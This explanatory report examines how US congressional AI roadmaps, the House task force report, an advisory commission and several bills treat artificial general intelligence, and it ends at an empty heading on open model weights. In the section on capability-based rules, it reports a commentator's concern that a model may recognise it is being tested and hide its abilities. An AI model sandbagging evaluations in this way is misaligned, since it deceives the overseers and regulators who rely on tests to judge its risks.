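# How US congressional AI roadmaps and task force reports treat artificial general intelligence

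## How Congress writes AI reports, and what AGI means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common name for AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Experts have never agreed on an exact definition. The US Congress turned to AI in 2023, after ChatGPT had introduced the technology to the wider public, and by the end of 2024 members of both parties had written two major documents on how the country should respond. On May 15, 2024, the four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known here as the Senate roadmap. A House task force of 24 members published a far longer report on December 17, 2024. Related sources include hearings, policy frameworks, a commission's annual report and several bills. Across all these sources, views differ on whether AGI is something to study first,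 guard against or build before China does.

### Who writes what in Congress

Congress does most of its formal work in standing committees, which are permanent panels that each cover a field such as finance or the armed services. The Congress of 2025–2026 has 20 in the House and 16 in the Senate. A standing committee examines bills in its field, oversees the agencies that work there and recommends measures to its chamber, according to *Committee Types and Roles* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress. The parties nominate a committee's members and the full chamber elects them. Members gather information at hearings, which the U.S. Senate's *Committees FAQ* sorts into four types: legislative, oversight, investigative, and hearings on the president's nominees. In May 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on rules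 for AI. The witnesses included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

AI fits this system badly because it touches health, defence, copyright and labour. For such subjects, a chamber can pass a resolution to set up a select committee, which may study a problem and sometimes handle bills. Congressional leaders chose less formal arrangements for AI.

The terms "working group" and "task force" have no fixed meaning. Both are common names for informal groups of members, and each recent session of Congress has had hundreds of these groups, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups* (2023). A group that registers with the House may use some office resources but has "no separate corporate or legal identity", and the Senate has never adopted regulations that expressly recognise such groups. The two AI groups stood out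 because of the rank of the people behind them. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had the most control over what the Senate voted on. He formed the working group with three colleagues, and nobody appointed them. In the House, the Speaker and the minority leader picked the task force's members. But neither group could take in a bill, amend it or send it to the floor.

A congressional advisory commission is more formal, and its members mostly come from outside Congress. The law doesn't define the term, so the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) uses a five-part working definition: Congress establishes the body, it is temporary, it advises or commemorates, members of Congress appoint at least some of its members, and it reports to Congress. By that definition, Congress created 174 commissions between 1989 and 2025. One was the National Security Commission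 on Artificial Intelligence, created in 2018. Its final report is the source of the senators' spending target of at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has the most to say about AGI of any commission, but it is not on that list, presumably because it is permanent. Congress created it in October 2000 to report every year on the security implications of trade with China. The two party leaders in each chamber each appoint three of its 12 members for renewable two-year terms, according to the commission's *About Us*. Unlike the Senate working group, it takes testimony in public.

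A bill is the only one of these documents that can become law. Any member can introduce one, but it becomes law only if both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. Until then, it has no more legal force than a roadmap, and it lapses if Congress has not passed it by the end of the two-year term. A report can discuss AGI without defining it, but a law has to specify what triggers its legal duties. A senator who wants a law about AGI therefore has to define AGI or choose another trigger, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model.

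The recommendations in a roadmap or task force report are not binding. The groups that write them cannot carry them out, so a committee must draft a bill or an agency must act under powers it already has. Commissions' recommendations are also "only advisory", according to the Congressional Research Service, and in most cases Congress need not respond to them. The senators addressed most of their requests to "the relevant committees", which they "encourage" to act. They asked for committees to define AGI but set no deadline and did not say which committee should do it.

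### Four senators and nine forums

Schumer, a Democrat from New York, set out his plan, the SAFE Innovation Framework, in June 2023. He argued that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was inadequate and promised a series of "Insight Forums" instead (Miller 2023, *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*). His partners were Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, and Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico.

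The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group began with three educational briefings for senators in the summer of 2023. It described the last as the first classified briefing for all senators on AI alone. Nine AI Insight Forums followed between September 13 and December 6. After the opening session, they covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, risk, and national security. More than 150 experts from companies, universities, unions and civil rights groups took part. Senators moderated, and the four hosts opened the sessions to all their colleagues and relevant staff.

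These sessions were private. The four senators said they wanted an "unvarnished discussion" between people who seldom talk to one another, and privacy may well have helped. It also left outsiders with less information than a public hearing would have. The roadmap's appendix names the participants and links to their written statements, but Miller had to rely largely on interviews with attendees and summaries from Schumer's office to learn what people said in the room.

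In June, Schumer announced a forum session on "guarding against doomsday scenarios". That phrase was still part of the title when the forum met in December and discussed AGI, among other subjects. The roadmap lists the forum as "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", though the senators' introduction names "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios" among the concerns that brought them together.

The Senate AI Working Group meant its roadmap to inform the committees' work, and said it aimed to "complement" the usual process. After the last forum, Rounds told reporters that it was time for the committees "to actually step in". In May 2024, shortly before publication, Schumer said that the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan". Different committees would instead turn parts of the 31-page roadmap into legislation, according to Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI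 Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*. As majority leader, Schumer could give such bills floor time, but he could not make a committee write them.

### The House task force

The House started later than the Senate and formed a larger group. On February 20, 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, each appointed twelve members to a task force, giving the parties equal numbers even though Republicans held the House majority. The 24 members came from 20 committees. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, chaired the task force, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who calls himself a "recovering Computer Science major", was co-chair.

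Accounts of the task force's assignment differ slightly. Speaker Mike Johnson's office (2024) promised a report with "guiding principles, forward-looking recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals", which the members would develop in consultation with the committees. GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* said the task force would "not write legislation". In December, Hakeem Jeffries's office no longer mentioned policy proposals. Its release, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, said the finished report contained guiding principles and "forward-looking recommendations that may be appropriate". Press releases are weak evidence, but the change fits a group that needed members of both parties to agree on a very wide range of subjects.

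Lieu said the members had done their best with the information they had, but "we don't know what we don't know", and the report was "only the first step". It came out less than three weeks before the 118th Congress ended, too late for that Congress to do much with it. So Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, read it as a starting point for policy in the next Congress, and the Senate roadmap as more of a starting point for further discussion. Ami Bera, a Democratic member of the task force, told NOTUS for *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* that he hoped the group would continue.

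### AGI and the words around it

Four terms recur in these documents, and people often confuse them. General-purpose AI is a system that can handle many kinds of task. The same chatbot can draft a contract, repair code and explain a medical scan, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the frontier models of 2023 no longer qualify in 2026. Both terms apply to products that people already use, and neither implies a comparison with human ability.

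The usual test for AGI is whether a system can match people at most or all cognitive tasks, though there is disagreement about which people, which tasks, and how reliably. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. The senators wrote of "general purpose AI systems achieving AGI", which suggests that they saw AGI as something existing systems might grow into rather than a separate invention.

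AGI is easily confused with superintelligence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half of the definition describes systems that at least match humans, but the second describes systems that beat the best physicist at physics and the best lawyer at law, which is close to superintelligence. The difference matters because a country might reach the first goal years before the second, and the risks are not the same.

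A text can also discuss very capable AI without using the term AGI, as one passage on national security in the Senate roadmap does. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wanted committees to work out when an AI system becomes so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. As a model, the group pointed to how the Department of Energy handles Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. This standard depends on the damage a system could do, however general or narrow it is. A system that excelled only at designing pathogens could qualify for classification without being AGI by anyone's definition. A search for "AGI" would miss this passage, so counting how often the term appears is a poor measure of how seriously a report takes advanced AI.

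### Four positions and a timeline

Members of Congress and their advisers have taken four main positions. Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young wanted committees to define AGI and assess its likelihood and risks before anyone makes policy for it. The House task force favoured sectoral regulation, in which the agencies that already oversee fields such as health or finance set the AI rules for them. A third group wants laws against extreme risks, meaning mass-scale harms such as AI-aided biological weapons or loss of human control over AI. This group includes Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, who wrote a framework in April 2024 and a bill that December, and Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who introduced a bill in September 2025. The US-China commission wanted the United States to win a race to AGI, and asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", a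 reference to the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

The commission made that proposal in November 2024, according to the Reuters report *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024). The proposal falls between the two main documents in the sequence below.

| Date | Document or event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on rules for AI | Committee hearing |
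| June 2023 | Schumer's SAFE Innovation Framework | One leader's policy objectives |
| September 13 to December 6, 2023 | Nine AI Insight Forums | Private discussions |
| February 20, 2024 | Launch of the House task force | Appointment by party leaders |
| April 2024 | Framework on extreme AI risks by Romney, Reed, Moran and King | Proposal by four senators |
| May 15, 2024 | Senate roadmap | Working group document |
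| November 19, 2024 | Annual report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Advisory commission report |
| December 17, 2024 | House report | Task force report |
| December 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, from Romney and colleagues | Bill; lapsed in January 2025 |
| September 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Hawley and Blumenthal | Bill |

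## The Senate roadmap: define and assess AGI before making policy

Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young used the term AGI in only two passages of their 31-page roadmap, both in the national security chapter, the final one before the appendix. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) counted more than 80 recommendations in the whole document. Other passages deal with very capable AI without calling it AGI, and some of those would matter well before anyone agreed on what AGI is.

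| Subject | Chapter and page | What the senators asked committees to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Doomsday scenarios" | Introduction, p. 2 | Nothing directly |
| General-purpose AI that could displace workers | AI and the Workforce, p. 10 | Explore the effects and develop a policy framework |
| Capabilities-based risk regime | Safeguarding Against AI Risks, pp. 16–17 | Consider rules that depend on what a system can do |
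| Testing before release | Safeguarding Against AI Risks, p. 17 | Work out when the law should require it |
| Adversaries' AI, including AGI | National Security, p. 18 | Consider legislation to strengthen monitoring |
| AGI itself | National Security, p. 19 | Define it, assess it, then develop a policy framework |
| Export controls on powerful AI | National Security, p. 19 | Work out when, or if, they should apply |
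| Classification of powerful AI | National Security, p. 20 | Work out when a system should become a state secret |

### The two passages on AGI

On page 18, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group acknowledged that US intelligence agencies already monitor AI "developed by adversaries, including artificial general intelligence (AGI)". It encouraged committees to consider legislation to strengthen and continue this work. The senators spelled out the term here, where it first appears, but did not explain it. An analyst watching for a rival's AGI needs to know what would count. A Chinese model might write software as well as a good engineer but be unable to plan a laboratory experiment, and the senators gave no way to decide whether that was AGI.

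The roadmap makes no matching request about AGI at American companies. It comes closest in the chapter on risks, where it suggests exploring an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which AI companies and the federal government would exchange information about risks.

In the main passage, a page later, the senators recognised "the significant level of uncertainty and unknowns" about general-purpose AI reaching AGI. They also acknowledged no wide agreement on a definition of AGI or on the "threshold by which it will officially be achieved". They asked the relevant committees to define AGI better with the help of experts, and to assess its likelihood and the magnitude of its risks. The committees would then develop "an appropriate policy framework based on that analysis".

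An ordinary risk assessment considers both likelihood and magnitude, and Congress would need both to decide how to prepare for AGI. But a likelihood means little without a time period. The senators did not ask how likely AGI was by 2030 or by 2050, and they gave no date or probability of their own. Elsewhere they mentioned "short-, medium-, and long-term risks" without saying how many years each term covered. A committee could therefore answer the question as written without telling Congress how long it might have to prepare.

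The request is also vaguer than others in the same document, because the senators named no bill on AGI and didn't say who should write the report. Elsewhere they endorsed several bills by number and wanted the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report on laws and regulations that affect AI innovation.

The next item on the page is a suggestion to use advanced AI to manage space debris, and the one after that concerns the electricity AI consumes. Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, observed that the group took "a broad conception of national security", so AGI's placement beside these items is weak evidence of how seriously the senators took it. But a committee clerk who looked for guidance on AGI in the chapter "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" would not find the term there.

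### Doomsday scenarios and displaced workers

The senators mentioned "doomsday scenarios" in their introduction but did not describe any. The phrase is not in any recommendation and appears again only in the appendix, in a summary of the eighth forum.

The passage on workers comes closer to the usual meaning of AGI. The senators wrote about "increasingly capable general-purpose AI systems" with "the potential to displace human workers", and asked for a policy framework that would include ways to combat disruptive job losses. Employers pay for many cognitive tasks, so an AGI might be used for much of the country's office work.

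The senators did not need a definition of AGI to address job displacement, because statisticians can count lost jobs without one. They spoke well of a bill, S. 2138, that would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics record job displacement, new jobs and changes in the skills employers want. Such figures would show displacement only after it had begun. The senators' more concrete remedies were training, retraining and "upskilling", which depend on people still having work they can do better or more cheaply than a machine. That may remain true for a long time, but AGI could make it false, and the senators left that possibility to the future framework.

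In *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, a line-by-line commentary in his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that retraining programmes work even now. The only proposals he had so far heard for the larger problem were a universal basic income (regular payments to everyone) and various disguised ways of paying people for work that nobody needs.

### Rules that depend on what a system can do

Experts at the forums had proposed several ways to decide which AI systems need rules. One was to use technical specifications, such as the computing power used to train a model or its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it). Another was to sort systems by use and treat hiring tools differently from diagnostic tools. The senators encouraged committees to consider a regime that "focuses on the capabilities of AI systems", protects companies' proprietary information and leaves room for innovation.

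In practice, officials would first have to decide which abilities are dangerous, such as giving a novice effective help with a biological weapon. Testers would then check whether a model had those abilities. Developers of models above a set level would have extra duties, which might include an independent audit or tighter security. The senators listed many of the tools for this: red-teaming (attacking a system to find its failings), isolated test environments, auditing standards, and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report faults). They did not choose the dangerous abilities, the level or the duties. In the meantime, they encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that "cannot meet industry standards".

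Such a regime could operate without defining AGI. Its duties would apply to any model that can help a novice make a pathogen, whatever else the model can do. It could also cover AGI when it arrived, if the tests kept up with new capabilities.

Mowshowitz worried more that tests would miss a model's capabilities than that they would overstate them. A tester may write poor prompts, or leave out software tools and extra training that a user will add later. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. In Mowshowitz's view, these problems become much more severe once models are plausibly smarter than the people who judge their answers.

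Where tests cannot measure capabilities directly, the senators suggested that committees explore "proxy metrics that may be used in the interim", but they did not name any. The obvious candidate is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. In *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, argued that compute is objective and had so far been the best predictor of a model's capabilities before testing. It also acknowledged that better methods can produce the same capabilities with less compute, and that a company can design a model to stay just under a threshold. The institute therefore proposed several thresholds, any one of which would trigger an audit and a licence. Its examples were 10²⁵ calculations, 100 billion parameters, two trillion tokens (fragments of words) of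 training data, or a certain score on a test.

Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security liked the roadmap for nearly the opposite reason. She told Lawfare that rules on biological risk should follow "the specific capabilities of certain types of systems" rather than proxies such as compute, because rules targeted this way would leave most innovation alone. The senators treat direct tests as the goal and proxies as a stopgap, which is compatible with both views. A statute would also have to specify how good a test must be before it can replace a proxy, which the roadmap does not do.

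The senators were similarly cautious about testing before release, asking for an analytical framework on "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation". Mowshowitz's closing list of the roadmap's proposals overstated this as "Requiring safety testing of frontier models before release". In his closer reading, he correctly noted that the senators had not said whether the developer, an outside evaluator or the government would run the tests. He also noticed an assumption that only the release of a model is dangerous. A company could use a very capable model internally for months, and a test just before release would come too late to prevent harm during that time.

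President Trump later adopted a voluntary form of early testing in Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights*, the order lets the government test powerful models for up to 30 days before their developers share them with other trusted partners. The order deals with AI's cyber capabilities, and agencies including the National Security Agency use a "classified benchmarking process" to decide which models it covers. Semafor reported that the White House does not plan to publish the details of its evaluation framework. The executive branch has picked the kind of capability-based threshold the senators hoped for, but outsiders cannot check or reuse it.

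### Export controls on AI models

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system. The senators asked committees for a framework to determine "when, or if, export controls should be placed on powerful AI systems". They also wanted them to find out whether the bureau needed new powers and whether security mechanisms built into AI chips were feasible.

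Export controls are harder to design for a model than for a chip, which has to be physically shipped. Most customers never receive the model file, because they send their questions to the developer's computers and get answers back. The senators did not say whether a foreigner's use of a model in this way should count as an export, or how powerful a model would have to be for controls to apply.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied such controls to Mythos and Fable, two models from the AI company Anthropic. A letter of June 12 required a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm called the extension of export controls to models, and to access to them, unprecedented. Anthropic argued that it could comply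 only by shutting the models off for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. Fable 5 had been out for three days. The government's concerns included a perceived flaw that might let adversaries get around the models' safeguards, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. The department ended the directive on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

This export control was issued without the framework that the senators had requested. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government did not publish the order, so other developers could not learn from its text how to avoid the same treatment. While the models were still offline, the law firm Paul, Weiss described a "fabric of executive orders" and directives with no overarching federal regulations. It also warned that action after release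 may fail, particularly for open-source models.

Mowshowitz had raised that last problem in 2024. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned values needed to run a copy, and can't recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them. Mowshowitz thought that export controls on a model rule out publishing its weights. The Future of Life Institute supported a House bill, the ENFORCE Act, that would give the bureau clear authority over AI systems, and wanted it amended to treat publishing certain models as an export. The institute also argued that leading chips already had much of the hardware needed to confirm their location and shut down if someone moved them illegally.

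### Secrecy on the model of nuclear weapons

The proposal to classify the most dangerous AI systems, with Restricted Data as the model, goes further than export controls. Restricted Data is classified under a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, rather than under an executive order like most classified information in the United States. It covers subjects such as the design of nuclear weapons and the production of special nuclear material. Only the Department of Energy can initially determine that information belongs in the category or later release it. The classification does not expire automatically, according to the department's *A Classification Overview of Restricted Data (RD) and Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* (2010).

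The most unusual feature of nuclear secrecy is that nuclear weapons information is "born secret", even if a student works it out independently, as Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* Other information starts out open and becomes secret when an official acts. Their main example is a 1979 case about an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the journalist Howard Morland wrote for *The Progressive* using public material and interviews. The government argued that the danger lay in bringing the concepts together for the first time, and the court temporarily blocked publication. A language model also combines scattered public facts, so a court might treat its answers the same way.

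Zhang and Henderson suggest that existing law on nuclear information could treat a model differently from its answers. If people can extract nuclear secrets from published weights, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data. Perhaps only a dangerous answer would be Restricted Data if a company keeps the weights private and filters what users see. The senators' proposal was not limited to nuclear information. The Atomic Energy Act would be little help with a model that excelled at cyberattacks, so Congress would probably need to pass a new law.

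The nuclear comparison also fails on timing. The Department of Energy can list sensitive subjects in advance, so a weapons physicist knows before starting work that the results will be secret. An AI developer learns much of what a model can do only by testing it, after employees without security clearances have spent months building it. Mowshowitz wondered whether everyone at OpenAI and DeepMind might need a clearance by 2027 or so. The senators did not discuss that, whether a company could still sell access to a classified model, or how a model would lose its classification. Nuclear designs stay dangerous for decades, but rivals can match a leading AI model within months or a few years, after which secrecy protects very little.

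### Why define AGI first

Depending on its definition of AGI, a law could easily cover no developers or almost all of them. Suppose Congress had required a licence to build AGI in 2024. If AGI meant outperforming the sharpest human minds at every task, a developer could have avoided the licence by pointing to one task its system failed. If it meant only matching average human performance on a set of written exams, the law might have covered chatbots already on sale. Frazier described AGI for Lawfare's readers as "human-level learning, perception and cognitive flexibility". That description is fair, but a regulator could not test for it without first deciding which humans to compare the system with and how to measure flexibility.

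The right policy also depends on what the risk turns out to be. Mass unemployment would call for changes to taxes and benefits. AI that helped bioterrorists would call for testing and tighter security, and a system its makers could not control might call for a halt to its development. If Congress chose a policy before it knew the risk, it might spend its effort on the wrong problem, and the law would be hard to repeal. *Senate AI Working Group's Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, described "profound uncertainty and lack of consensus" about how to govern AI and welcomed the absence of a new AI regulator or mandatory licensing.

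Another reason to define AGI first is that several committees could claim jurisdiction over it. The senators urged all of them to agree on "shared clear definitions for all key terms". Without these, a company could count as building AGI under a defence law but not under a commerce law.

In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, Schumer based his case on what he called humility. Congress had long experience and expertise in fields such as health and defence, he said, "but not so in AI, because it's so new". But he put urgency first among his three principles and did not want bills to wait until all the others were ready. Laws on elections or deepfakes therefore did not have to wait for a definition of AGI. The speech did not mention AGI, and the risks he named included bias, job displacement and invasion of privacy.

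### Objections and replies

*FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* (Tegmark, 2024), published the day after the roadmap, praised the senators for recognising "the risks from AGI and other powerful AI systems". Max Tegmark called the roadmap a good step but wanted "more action as soon as possible", because he said companies were racing to build riskier systems without meaningful oversight. Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, had attended one of the forums and led a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments.

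A month later his institute, the Future of Life Institute, argued that agreeing on a definition of AGI was worthwhile but should not be a "prerequisite" for policy on advanced systems. It argued that risk rises along a spectrum, that systems most experts placed below AGI were already unpredictable, and that nothing special would happen when one crossed a "relatively arbitrary" line.

Laws often draw somewhat arbitrary lines, such as speed limits, so arbitrariness alone is a weak objection to using AGI as a threshold. A stronger objection is that the threshold may be in the wrong place. A model could become dangerous in biology or hacking years before it matched people at everything else, and a policy that began at AGI would miss it. But the senators had not made all policy wait for AGI. Their capabilities-based regime contains no such condition, and the institute cited it with approval. The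 two sides were closer on substance than the word "prerequisite" suggests.

The senators and the institute differed more over who should do the work and how fast. The senators had formed their working group partly because AI did not fit any single committee, but they left the hardest questions to "the relevant committees". The institute feared that this would delay legislation until it was too late, and that the November 2024 election would change both the people involved and their priorities. It wanted a federal authority for advanced AI and a requirement that developers prove a system safe before releasing it. The working group needed two Republicans to agree, and few in the party would have signed such a proposal in 2024.

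Mowshowitz, who is very worried about human extinction, was more favourable than one might expect. He thought the senators asked good questions and avoided mistakes in the risks chapter, but put off answering the questions ("They punt"). He had not expected the request to define and assess AGI, and called it "Very good". He was troubled that "existential" and "catastrophic" each appear only once, in the appendix, and that the document never mentions the idea of humans losing control over AI. He guessed that at least one person involved cared about extreme risks and got useful proposals in, while others were too sceptical to let the document state the reason for them. The text fits that guess, but he had no inside knowledge of the drafting.

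Other readers welcomed the same omission. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen cited the roadmap as evidence that the AI safety movement was finished, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute was glad that it did not mention existential risk by name. Mowshowitz replied that the measures he cared about were still in the text in some form. All three could cite the same text because the senators had asked for studies of strong measures without committing to any.

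The most common complaint was the lack of detail. In his survey of early reactions, Frazier found a shared sense that the roadmap was "woefully light on details", which surprised him given how much time and energy had gone into it. His article took no position on the recommendations. Schumer answered that the roadmap was meant to inform the committees, which could still produce bipartisan bills before the end of the year. His partner Todd Young was less hopeful. Asked a week before publication whether Congress would pass a big AI bill, he replied, "Not in the really near term", The Washington Times (2024) reported.

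Schumer's answer is reasonable for subjects such as elections, where the Rules Committee was already working on three bills, but it is weaker for AGI. Some of the experts at the forums had spent years thinking about AGI, yet apart from links to their written statements, the senators gave the committees no starting definition of AGI or estimate of its likelihood.

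## The House task force report: regulate by sector and in small steps

The House task force organised its report around the fields AI affects and the legal questions it raises. The report has chapters on health care, agriculture, small business, data privacy and national security, among others, but none on AGI. Its 15 chapters contain 66 findings and 89 recommendations (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*). The Senate roadmap makes more than 80 recommendations in 31 pages, so most of the House report's extra length is explanation.

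The report's recommendations follow seven principles. The three that matter most for AGI are that lawmakers should check whether an AI problem is really new, leave regulation to the agencies that already know each field, and legislate in small steps.

### AGI in the chapters and appendices

The senators put their request about AGI in their national security chapter. The matching House chapter starts from the premise that AI can both protect and harm national security, according to Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025), in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*. House members described the Defense Department's experiments with AI in logistics, operations and autonomous vehicles. They also discussed China at length, and reported that it had overtaken the United States in AI patent applications, journal publications and citations. They had "grave concerns"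 about the Chinese Communist Party's lower standards for using AI as a weapon. They recommended that Congress make oversight of national security uses of AI a priority and support AI training for the Defense Department's workforce. These concerns are mostly about what armies can do with the AI they have or will soon have, whereas the senators had also wanted stronger monitoring of rivals' work on AGI.

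The House report's research chapter defines AI research and development as the creation of processes "for learning from data, representing knowledge, and performing reasoning", which is broad enough to cover both a spam filter and an AGI. In the workforce chapter, members expected generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, to augment most jobs rather than replace them. Anyone who expects this has little reason to plan for a system that could do most cognitive work.

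In their chapter-by-chapter summary of the report, Kudrin and colleagues don't mention AGI, superintelligence, or humans losing control of AI. A summary can leave out passing remarks, so the terms may still occur somewhere in the report's 253 pages. But Kudrin and colleagues, three lawyers and law students, would probably have noticed if a chapter had made AGI a main subject.

Firmer evidence comes from the appendices, where the glossary defines foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and compute, but not AGI. Writers usually define the terms they rely on, so AGI probably played little part in the members' reasoning.

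Another appendix lists 15 topics for future study, and AGI is not among them. This omission is harder to explain than the missing chapter, because listing AGI would not have committed the members to any spending or position. The list does include antitrust and competition policy, which surprised Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty, who thought the subject deserved much more. The members may have considered AGI too speculative, or the 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats may have been unable to agree on how to describe it.

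The report also includes an appendix on the difficulty of defining AI, which mentions "frontier AI" in passing. The task force had no duty to answer the senators' request for a definition of AGI, since senators cannot assign work to House members, but few other groups in the House were as well placed to attempt one.

### New problems and old ones

The task force wanted lawmakers to sort AI problems by how new they are before legislating. Some problems are new because AI can do things no earlier technology could. Others existed before AI but have changed significantly because of it, and many have barely changed. Sorting them helps Congress avoid duplicating laws that already work.

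AI leaves the problem of discrimination in lending much the same. A bank that turns down applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a computer model makes the decision. Telephone fraud has changed more, because a swindler can now cheaply imitate the voice of a victim's grandchild. Banks and police may need new methods even if the offence stays the same. An AI agent that chose a target and attacked it without instructions would be closer to a new problem, because criminal liability usually depends on what a person intended.

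Jason Green-Lowe, then executive director of the Center for AI Policy, welcomed this part of the report. His advocacy group was concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. In the statement that Iyer and Hendrix collected, he noted the members' acknowledgement that AI brings some "truly new" risks. He also quoted their view that, when an issue is recent, Congress should "more thoroughly consider how well existing regulatory regimes address that issue".

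AGI would be new on almost any reading, since no earlier technology could do most of what people do with their minds. A member who applied the task force's test to AGI would therefore have to examine closely whether existing law was enough. But the test sorts problems by kind, and legislators also need to know how large a problem might be and how soon it might arrive. The senators had asked about likelihood and magnitude, but not timing. Their questions would work well with the House's test, and neither document prevents a committee from using both.

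### An agency for each field

House members called for "a flexible sectoral regulatory framework", as quoted in Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*. They said light regulation and "a thriving innovation ecosystem" help keep the United States ahead in AI.

Under sectoral regulation, the Food and Drug Administration would judge AI that reads medical scans and bank supervisors would judge AI that approves loans, since both already do similar work. The same model could face strict rules in a hospital and hardly any in a video game, which makes sense because a mistake in the hospital can kill someone. This approach depends on agencies that understand AI, so the task force also recommended giving sectoral regulators the resources and knowledge to deal with AI risks in their fields.

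Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours new technology, thought the task force had been precise about "what to regulate, who should regulate it, and how". He believed it had avoided overreach by focusing on risks that existing laws do not adequately cover.

Sectoral regulation works less well for risks that arise before a model enters any sector. Suppose a company trains a very capable model and uses it only internally, and a thief copies it. The company has sold no medical device and made no loan, so neither the Food and Drug Administration nor a bank supervisor has an obvious reason to step in. AGI would widen this gap because it would be useful in nearly every field, and each agency could examine the uses in its own sector without anyone examining the whole system. A capabilities-based regime like the one the senators suggested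 would start with the model itself.

The task force's recommendations on testing were a partial answer. It wanted Congress to support research on evaluating AI systems and to promote common standards for evaluation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards, would keep giving other agencies technical support. Good tests would be useful for AGI too, because regulators can't respond to a capability that nobody has measured. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, said that current evaluations often rely more on "vibes" than on verifiable results. He praised the report's preference for standards that industry and other interested groups develop. But NIST's standards are generally voluntary, and a company that fails a voluntary test can still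 release its model.

### Why small steps

The task force thought it unreasonable to expect Congress to deal with AI all at once. Its members admitted that "we do not know what we do not know". In remarks that Hakeem Jeffries's office released, Lieu blamed rapid change in software and hardware.

For example, the task force held back from recommending legislation on AI's effects on intellectual property while courts considered lawsuits that authors and artists had brought against AI companies over the use of their work as training data. Radsch called this "exactly wrong", arguing that an industry would establish itself on other people's work during the years the lawsuits took to finish.

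The members were similarly careful about state AI laws. The task force described several ways Congress could override them, known as federal preemption, including uniform national rules, a temporary ban on state action, and federal standards that serve as a minimum or maximum. It also recognised that states can experiment and tailor their laws more easily than Congress can, and it recommended a study. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally liked the incremental approach, complained that the report "completely punts" on the question. The report's caution thus frustrated both Thierer, who wanted relief from a growing patchwork of state rules, and Radsch, who wanted more regulation of AI companies.

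Ignorance about the future is a good reason to avoid sweeping laws, but also a reason to prepare for surprises. Small steps work best when harm builds gradually and visibly, because regulators then have time to correct a bad rule or tighten a weak one. AGI might not allow that time. If a developer's systems improved quickly, Congress might have only months between the first clear warning and serious harm, and it rarely passes a major law that fast.

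An incremental approach also needs someone to decide on the next step. According to Kudrin and colleagues, the task force's work ended when it delivered the report, so the members who had learned most about the subject no longer had a joint forum for deciding what to do next. A new administration was about to take office, and the incoming vice president, JD Vance, had expressed "real concern" about "preemptive overregulation". Kudrin and colleagues thought it unclear whether the report would influence Congress.

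### A worked case: open model weights

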